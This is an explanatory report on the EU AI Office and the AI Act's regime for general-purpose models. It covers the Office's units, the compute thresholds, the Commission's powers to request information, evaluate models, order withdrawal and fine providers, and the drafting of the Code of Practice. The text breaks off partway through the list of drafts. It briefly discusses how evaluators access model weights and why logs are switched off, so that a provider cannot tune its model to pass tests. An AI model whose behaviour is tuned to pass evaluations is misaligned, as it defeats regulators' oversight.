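# The EU AI Office as a precedent for supranational oversight of general-purpose AI models

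## The AI Office and the models it oversees

The European AI Office is the department of the European Commission that carries out its tasks under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Much of the Office's work concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. A single model of this kind can write, program, translate and answer questions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from the models' developers, evaluate the models itself and fine the developers. The Office is the nearest of very few working examples for people who want an authority above national governments to oversee the most advanced AI.

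The EU has 27 member states. Its executive, the Commission, proposes nearly all EU legislation and enforces it against states and companies where the treaties or a particular law give it that job. Two other institutions turn the Commission's proposals into law: the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit. The Council decides most subjects by qualified majority, so a government can lose a vote and still have to apply the result. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg hears legal challenges to what the other institutions do. The AI Act went through this ordinary process. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future 'European Artificial Intelligence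 Office'*. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

The Commission set up the Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political agreement, so that preparations could begin before the Act became law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), in force since 21 February 2024, established the Office within the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), rather than as a new agency. The Office works under that department's annual management plan. Its officials were to come from the department's existing staff, and its operating money from an existing EU funding programme for digital technology.

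The AI Office is a department of the European Commission. Unlike an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, it has no legal personality or management board of its own. Under the founding decision, its staff investigate possible infringements, evaluate models and help to prepare decisions, which the Commission then makes. Because the Commission is a political executive, the Office is not a precedent for an independent AI regulator.

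### The Office's units and the bodies around it

The Office had five units when the Commission presented it in May 2024, and EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described what each would do. A year after the launch, it had a sixth unit, for health, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

- Regulation and Compliance coordinates the way the Act applies across the EU and contributes to investigations and sanctions.
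- AI Safety identifies the systemic risks of very capable models and works on tests and on measures to reduce those risks.
- Excellence in AI and Robotics supports and funds research and development.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination follows trends and investment and encourages businesses to adopt AI.
- AI for Societal Good runs the Office's international work on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
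- AI in Health and Life Science deals with AI in medicine and biology.

A lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs work alongside the units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

Only the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit do what most people would recognise as a regulator's work. The other four units promote AI or put it to use. This mixture was deliberate, as the founding decision charges the Office with enforcing the Act, speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI, and helping the EU's competitiveness. The number of units overstates the emphasis on promoting and using AI, though, since AI Safety alone has more than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The same managers are still responsible for both enforcement and promotion,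 and a department that has to help an industry grow may hesitate to order a product off the market.

Three outside bodies advise the Office. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, who coordinate the work of their national authorities and advise on policy but do not share the Office's powers. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, who can send the Commission a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", about a model they consider dangerous. The Advisory Forum gathers views from industry, start-ups, universities, think tanks and civil society. None of the three can give orders to developers.

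### Which models and which companies the rules cover

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that someone builds with it, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Most of the Act concerns systems and imposes stricter duties for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Regulating by use fits poorly with a model that thousands of companies will use for thousands of purposes, many of which its developer cannot foresee. The Act has a separate chapter for such models, which places duties on the developer.

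A general-purpose AI model, in the legal definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of downstream product. Those words leave plenty of room for argument at the lower end. To narrow it, the Commission published the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), two weeks before the duties began to apply. Their test, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises it, looks for more than 10^23 floating point operations of training and an ability to generate text, speech, images or video. (A floating point operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on decimal numbers. 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.)

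The duties fall on the provider. According to the Act's definition, as reproduced by Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, a provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. *Article 3*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines placing on the market as first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company can do that by offering a download, putting the model on a cloud service, or opening an online programming interface through which customers send requests to a model on the company's own computers. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers that the rules apply wherever the company has its offices. The chapter would matter much less otherwise, because most of the leading developers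 are American or Chinese.

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It is unclear how far this exclusion extends, which matters because a developer may build, test and use a very capable model for months before releasing anything.

### The class with systemic risk

The Act gives extra safety and security duties to providers of a smaller class of general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". The rationale is that the most capable models could cause harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market or the public at large. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model can qualify in two ways. Suitable tests and benchmarks may show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, that its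 capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, so the Act adds a shortcut. If training took more than 10^25 floating point operations in total, the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities. Researchers commonly estimate that total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

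Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the model falls under the presumption. With the same text, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. It would reach the much lower 10^23 mark at only 1.1 billion, which gives some idea of how many models are general-purpose in the Commission's sense without coming anywhere near the systemic-risk class. (Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For these the formula should count the fraction in use.)

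A threshold based on computation is practical because a company has to book machines before it starts training, so it knows roughly how much computation it will use. Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces, relies on this. It says the provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, so the Office can find out about a model while it is still in training.

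The threshold's weakness is that computation is only a stand-in for capability. Better algorithms and data let developers get more from each operation, so a model below the threshold today may outperform one that was above it two years ago. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology. Article 51 has the Commission amend it, when necessary, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and Council can block. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In the meantime, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of computation among the criteria, and the Commission's questions and answers add the number of users and the model's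 access to tools. The systemic-risk class therefore depends on the Commission's judgement as well as the computation threshold, and the quality of that judgement depends on the technical experts available to it.

### The international network, and who else has binding powers

Other governments have built up similar technical expertise, usually in an "AI safety institute" that tests advanced models. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, the network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement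 and evaluations driven forward* announced. The network develops evaluation methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, which developers are not required to follow, covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities during a test.

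Within this network, the European Union has binding powers over developers, and South Korea now does too. The EU itself is the member, rather than the AI Office, and its powers belong to the Commission.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of very large AI systems throughout their life, and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry has legal powers over both domestic and foreign developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, it can inspect a company's premises, compel the company to hand over data and issue corrective orders. It can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

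The Korean ministry's powers are also much weaker than the Commission's, at least for now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists criteria for the Article 32 duties that include more than 10^26 operations of training, ten times the EU figure, along with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would not qualify. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. Cooley's list includes fines for defying an order or refusing an inspection, but no separate fine for neglecting the safety duty itself. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that this would exceed 9 billion euros for Google's parent, Alphabet. The Korean ministry has also put off most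 investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm. In August 2026 its detailed rules for Article 32 were still a draft, and BSA (2026), a software industry association, was urging the ministry to delay them until a wider review of the Act ended.

South Korea's member institute has a different role from its ministry. The AI Safety Institute is an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said at the opening that it would support Korean companies "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, 2024). In the EU, by contrast, the same department evaluates models and prepares fines. The UK, home of the best-known institute, relies on existing regulators and has added "no new explicit legal obligations", according to White & Case. California, which is not a member of the network,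 passed a law on developers of frontier models in September 2025.

At least two members of the network, the EU and South Korea, have laws in force that impose binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. The EU's penalties are far heavier than South Korea's, and the EU is the network's only member that is not a single state.

### Supranational authority and cooperation between governments

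Only that last difference matters for a precedent. An authority is supranational when its decisions bind states, or companies within them, without a fresh decision by each state. South Korea's ministry is a national authority whose jurisdiction includes foreign companies. The network is a form of cooperation between governments. Its members compare methods, and each is then free to act as it chooses at home.

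A permanent organisation with a headquarters and a founding treaty can still belong on the cooperative side. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Those aims commit governments to work together but do not include a power to inspect a developer's files or fine it, and a body with such aims can do little about a company whose home government declines to act.

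When the Commission demands documents from a developer in Paris, the French government cannot vote on the demand or veto it. France and the other member states consented beforehand, by joining a union that can make law by majority and by adopting the AI Act through the Council. Political scientists call this transfer of decision-making power delegation. A single Commission decision takes effect in 27 countries, but the Commission's power depends on access to their common market. A developer in California has to answer to the Commission because it offers its models in Europe, and the Commission has little power over a model that never reaches Europe.

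## How the AI Act gave the Commission sole power over general-purpose models

The Commission did not ask for power over general-purpose models when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft had no rules for them. The draft regulated AI systems by their intended use, much as EU law regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. Each country's market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, would enforce the rules, and a board of national representatives would help them stay consistent. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models only later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

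### The negotiations of 2023

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It left the Commission to decide later, in secondary legislation, how the duties for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose AI. Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, after half a year of public excitement and alarm about ChatGPT. It wanted binding duties for developers of "foundation models", the usual name at the time for large models that many products can share. It also wanted an AI Office with its own legal personality, independent of the Commission. That office would mainly have coordinated, advised and monitored, while national authorities kept the power to fine.

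The idea that the Commission alone should police these models took shape in the closed talks between the institutions in the autumn of 2023. Neither side had proposed it at the start. Negotiators were then working on a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. The case for a central enforcer was largely practical. The same model reaches customers in all 27 countries, so 27 authorities would have had to read the same files and run the same tests, and could have disagreed about the results. Few of them could have hired people able to test a frontier model.

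At a meeting on 10 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, regardless of who would enforce them, and the talks broke down. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology to "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish "model cards", which describe a model's abilities and limits, and would follow a code of conduct. Breaking the code would carry no penalty at first. France and Germany each had a young company in mind, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both were trying to catch up with much richer American rivals, which could more easily absorb the fixed cost of compliance.

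The main argument on the other side was that, without binding duties for developers, legal responsibility would fall on the companies that build products on their models. A firm that turned a model into a recruitment tool, for example, could neither inspect the training data nor fix the model. Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the AI Act in the Council. A law passes there if it has the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more states can block it if they have more than 35 percent of the population, and these three have about 47 percent.

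In the December agreement they lost their main demand. The duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. They gained a good deal in return, though:

- A developer can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, which preserves something of the self-regulation they had asked for.
- Open-source models outside the systemic-risk class escape most of the documentation duties. This suited Mistral, whose first models anyone could download.
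- The computation threshold for the extra safety duties was high. The Commission said at the time that it would catch OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European developer had announced a model of that size.

France kept objecting into 2024, but on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text. Parliament approved it in March and the Council in May. The Council could have adopted the law against the wishes of several governments, which probably helped bring the reluctant ones to a compromise. But because no ambassador opposed the transfer of power in the end, the AI Act is only weak evidence that a majority of states could impose this kind of oversight on a large state determined to resist it.

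### Why the power went to the Commission and not to an agency

*Recital 162*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, justifies central enforcement as the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. This explains why the EU received the power, but not why the Commission did, since a new EU agency could have pooled the same expertise.

An agency would have taken longer to set up, which counted against it. Legislators have to give an agency a legal foundation, a budget and a management board, and governments compete to host it, so the process can take years. The Commission could reassign officials from an existing department, and it had just begun to enforce the Digital Services Act directly against the largest online platforms.

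EU constitutional law also limits the powers that legislators can give to an agency. The limit comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission in the European Coal and Steel Community, charged steelmakers a levy to keep down the price of imported scrap, and it left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand. Under what lawyers still call the Meroni doctrine, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that would let the other body make economic policy. The treaties divide power among institutions that are each held to account, and a broad delegation would move the real choices to a body outside that arrangement.

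Read strictly, the doctrine would confine agencies to technical work. The Court relaxed it in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the short-selling case. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. After the financial crisis, the EU allowed one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The UK, then a member state, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the legislation limited the agency's discretion. The agency could act only if a threat to the financial system had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies and review its measures regularly, and a court could check its decisions against the conditions in the law.

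After 2014, an AI agency with power to order a model off the market was legally possible. But its founders would have had to write similarly tight conditions, which would have been difficult because nobody in 2023 could confidently list the dangers of models that did not yet exist. The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate", and to place a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Such open wording would have invited a challenge under Meroni if an agency had held the power. The recital does not mention the doctrine, and speed may have mattered more in the choice of the Commission. Anyone who wants to copy the EU's arrangement still faces a tension, because overseeing a fast-changing technology requires wide discretion, which within the EU belongs to a political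 institution.

### What providers have to do

Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex to the Act lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training and testing methods, the origin of the data, and the computation and energy used in training. The provider must give companies that build on the model a second set of documents, so that they can understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own duties. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers reserve their works from automated data mining. The policy must include a way to detect and respect these reservations. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for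 training.

Providers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the public summary, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, points to two further duties. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, with an exception for open-source models. The representative gives the Commission a contact within the EU when the developer is based elsewhere, such as in California or Hangzhou.

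For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce the systemic risks that it could create in the EU;
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
- to protect the model, and the machines on which it runs, against theft and attack.

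These duties are very general. Article 55 does not define an acceptable level of risk or prescribe a particular test. The provider makes the first judgement about its own model, and the Commission's powers exist to check that judgement.

### From monitoring to a withdrawal order

*Article 88* of the AI Act, as reproduced on the law firm website activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" these duties. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs something from a model's provider may ask the Commission to use its powers but cannot use them itself.

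The AI Office's work starts with monitoring. Article 89 lets it take the steps needed to check that providers comply with the Act and with any code of practice they have adopted. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider. The Commission opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) two days before its powers began. The Future of Life Institute considers these companies unusually well placed to notice a breach, because they hold some of the documentation and work with the model every day. But they also depend on the provider for a vital component, which gives them a reason not to complain. Members of the public have no such right to complain to the Commission. They can complain to a national market surveillance authority, and the Institute suggests that the authority could pass a concern about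 a model to the Commission, though this reading of the law is untested.

The Scientific Panel can also issue a warning, called a qualified alert. *Article 90*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, allows this when the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the members must support it. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

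#### Requests for information

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to request the documentation that providers must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Scientific Panel can also propose a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

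Other branches of EU law distinguish between two kinds of request for information. In competition cases, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", although the Commission can fine it for a false answer. If the Commission demands the information by formal decision, the company must reply, and the Commission can impose a penalty for each day of delay. The company can also challenge the decision in court. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office called its first requests in August 2026 "Simple request for information".

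The wording of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider for ignoring a "simple" request for information, which it cannot do in a competition case. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request as well as for misleading answers. A provider could still argue that replying is optional, because the request has the same name as in competition law and, as there, has to mention only the fines for bad answers. The Commission's rules of procedure do not settle the question and no court has ruled on it, so for now a prudent provider will answer.

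#### Evaluations and access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself rather than rely only on documents, which cover what the provider knows or chooses to record. The Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model in the top class to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert, without having to show that the documents were inadequate. The Office must first consult the AI Board, but the Board cannot block the evaluation.

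Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This left open how deeply the Commission could examine a model. An interface lets testers send questions and read the replies, much as a paying customer does. Testers who have the weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, can examine its internal workings or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards.

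The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out much of the enforcement procedure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission had decided to put the procedures for evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions into a single set of rules. National governments helped to shape the procedure through a committee of member-state representatives, which gave its opinion on the draft.

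Under the regulation, the Commission orders access in a decision that sets the technical means, conditions and deadline. Access may extend to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and testers may inspect and modify the state of the system while they use it. They can have any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test, and the Commission can require it to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and adjust its model to pass them.

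The depth of access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot routinely demand a model's weights. A provider with doubts about a request would probably argue that a less intrusive test would be enough. Copies of the weights are extremely valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services, and the regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols.

The Commission can appoint these outside experts from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list or through a tender. It judges an expert's independence by looking at shared ownership, staff or funding and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert, but only for failing the legal criteria. Finding enough qualified experts may be hard, because many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Christoph describes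 the pool of independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

#### Orders and binding commitments

The Commission's strongest powers over a model are in Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", it can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with one.

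Christoph describes the powers over information, evaluation and measures as steps designed to escalate in sequence. The Commission is likely to use them that way, but the Act requires an earlier evaluation only for an order to reduce a systemic risk, and that evaluation must have produced "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can order a model off the market, the harshest measure, without meeting that condition. A court would no doubt still expect it to show that a milder measure would not have worked, since EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

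A second oddity in the drafting is that the power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider of a systemic-risk model kept failing to report serious incidents, the Commission could fine it for breaking the Act but could not use this clause to order it to start reporting. The Commission could order measures against the underlying risk only after an evaluation. The gap may matter little in practice, because a fine can be as effective as an order in getting a provider to comply.

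A case can also end by agreement. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it uses any of these powers. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with the commitments procedure in competition law, in which a company promises to change its conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. A promise can take effect in weeks, while a contested order may spend years in court, but a regulator short of staff may accept vague promises. As a safeguard, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

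The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. The Commission can impose them before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and, at first sight, an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This could be the Commission's most important power in a crisis, but it may also be the most open to challenge, because the AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a provider could argue that a new power to stop a release is neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model without any prior finding, and that the regulation only describes an urgent version of the same power.

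*Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. An authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally hear the company before deciding and allow it at least ten working days to respond. If the danger is too urgent for that, it must hear the company afterwards.

### Fines and court review

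*Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that has, intentionally or negligently, done any of the following:

- broken the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or answered it wrongly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

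There is one maximum for all four:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of the provider's turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €300 million. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30 percent of a year's sales. Article 99, which covers most breaches of the rules on AI systems, limits fines for small and medium-sized companies to the lower of its two amounts, but Article 101 contains no such relief. The Commission must, however, keep each fine proportionate and take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and of any commitments the provider has made.

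Article 101 has no lower tier of fines, so concealing a breach carries the same maximum fine as the breach itself. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to answer a request or refuse access to a model. Those figures appear in Article 99, which applies them to companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems. If the lower maximum applied under Article 101, the company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined at most €100 million for refusing to let the Commission test its model, and some companies might accept that fine to keep a serious breach hidden.

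A company competing to lead the industry may still be able to afford a single fine. Competition law addresses prolonged non-compliance with daily penalties that accumulate until the company complies. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it does not specify when the Commission may impose one or how large it may be. The reference looks like it was left over from drafting, and the Commission would have a weak legal basis for imposing daily penalties.

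The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and order measures without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings only when it is considering a fine. It then has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, except for other companies' secrets. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, apart from the authorities' internal papers, but they may not share the confidential parts with their client.

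The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a provider gives a misleading answer on 1 September 2026, the Commission can fine it until September 2031. A further request in March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2035, and later steps could extend it to September 2036 at most. Time spent in court does not count towards these limits. A model can be obsolete within a year, so the Commission could impose a fine well after the model has left the market.

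A provider can challenge any of the Commission's decisions under the Act before the EU's courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of the case. If they find another kind of decision unlawful, such as an order to withdraw a model, they can annul it but cannot replace it with their own. They tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions and concentrate on whether it followed the procedure, gave reasons and avoided obvious errors. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so a provider that wants to keep its model on sale in the meantime has to ask the court for a temporary order.

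### When the duties and powers began

The duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The implementing regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. During 2026, two models from the same company could therefore have different legal positions because of their release dates.

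In the year before 2 August 2026, providers had binding duties that nobody could enforce. The Commission would struggle to fine a provider for a breach that ended during that year, because the power to fine did not yet exist and EU law forbids retroactive penalties. It would not have the same difficulty with a breach that continued beyond that date. The five-year limitation period for a continuing breach starts only when the breach ends, and a provider that never wrote its documentation is still in breach today.

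The AI Office used the year for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explain how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue and perhaps intensify. It may use its formal powers when a dialogue is not enough.

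Through this kind of dialogue, the Office learns how the companies work, and a provider may admit a problem more readily than in a reply drafted by its lawyers. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogue is demanding or merely friendly. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a group of researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission's leaders before August 2026, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Under Articles 90 to 93 and 101, the Commission "may" act, but no article obliges it to open a case, however strong the evidence.

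### What stayed with national governments

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but member states enforce most of the rules for AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this arrangement a hybrid. Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate AI systems and fine companies. It also needs a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27. This suggests that many countries would have been slow to supervise general-purpose models if the negotiators had left the job to them, although the other 19 may have made progress that the list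 doesn't show.

The distinction between models and systems is less clear in practice than on paper. If a bank uses a chatbot to assess loan applications and the chatbot discriminates, the cause may be the model, the bank's instructions or the combination of the two. The national authority is responsible for the system but cannot investigate the model's provider. It can get information about the model through the AI Office or ask the Commission to use its powers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this division of responsibility harder to apply and could delay intervention. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has since moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office, mainly those a company builds on its own model.

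Member states also kept military and national-security uses out of the Act. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone places on the market or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a company sells a general-purpose model to the public and also to a defence ministry, the Commission can still demand documents about the model and test it, because the model is on the civilian market. The Commission has no authority over how the ministry uses a system built on that model purely for defence. The rules for general-purpose models also do not cover a model that a government develops for its armed forces and never places on the market, however capable it is.

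## How the Code of Practice was written and what it requires

The Code of Practice supplies the detail that Articles 53 and 55 leave out. The EU leaves this kind of work to its standards bodies for high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that formal standard-setting did not suit the short timetable for general-purpose models. Article 56 of the Act therefore set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a voluntary code and put the AI Office in charge of organising it.

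### Nine months of drafting

The Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a public consultation, which drew almost 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the first online plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, companies that build on those models, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. Four working groups then covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and governance measures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

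The Office ran the process, but the text was written by 13 independent experts it had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. Nine of them led the three groups on systemic risk and wrote the longest part of the code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical measures. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

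The experts published three drafts before the final version, and participants could comment on each in meetings or in writing.

- The first draft, of 14 November 2024, was a basis for discussion.
- The second, of 19 December, added detail and took more account of a provider's size. It also split the risks into those that providers had to assess and a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration".
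- The third, of 11 March 2025, had two commitments for all providers and 16 for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did without key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders a yardstick for each promise, and tightened the reporting duties instead.
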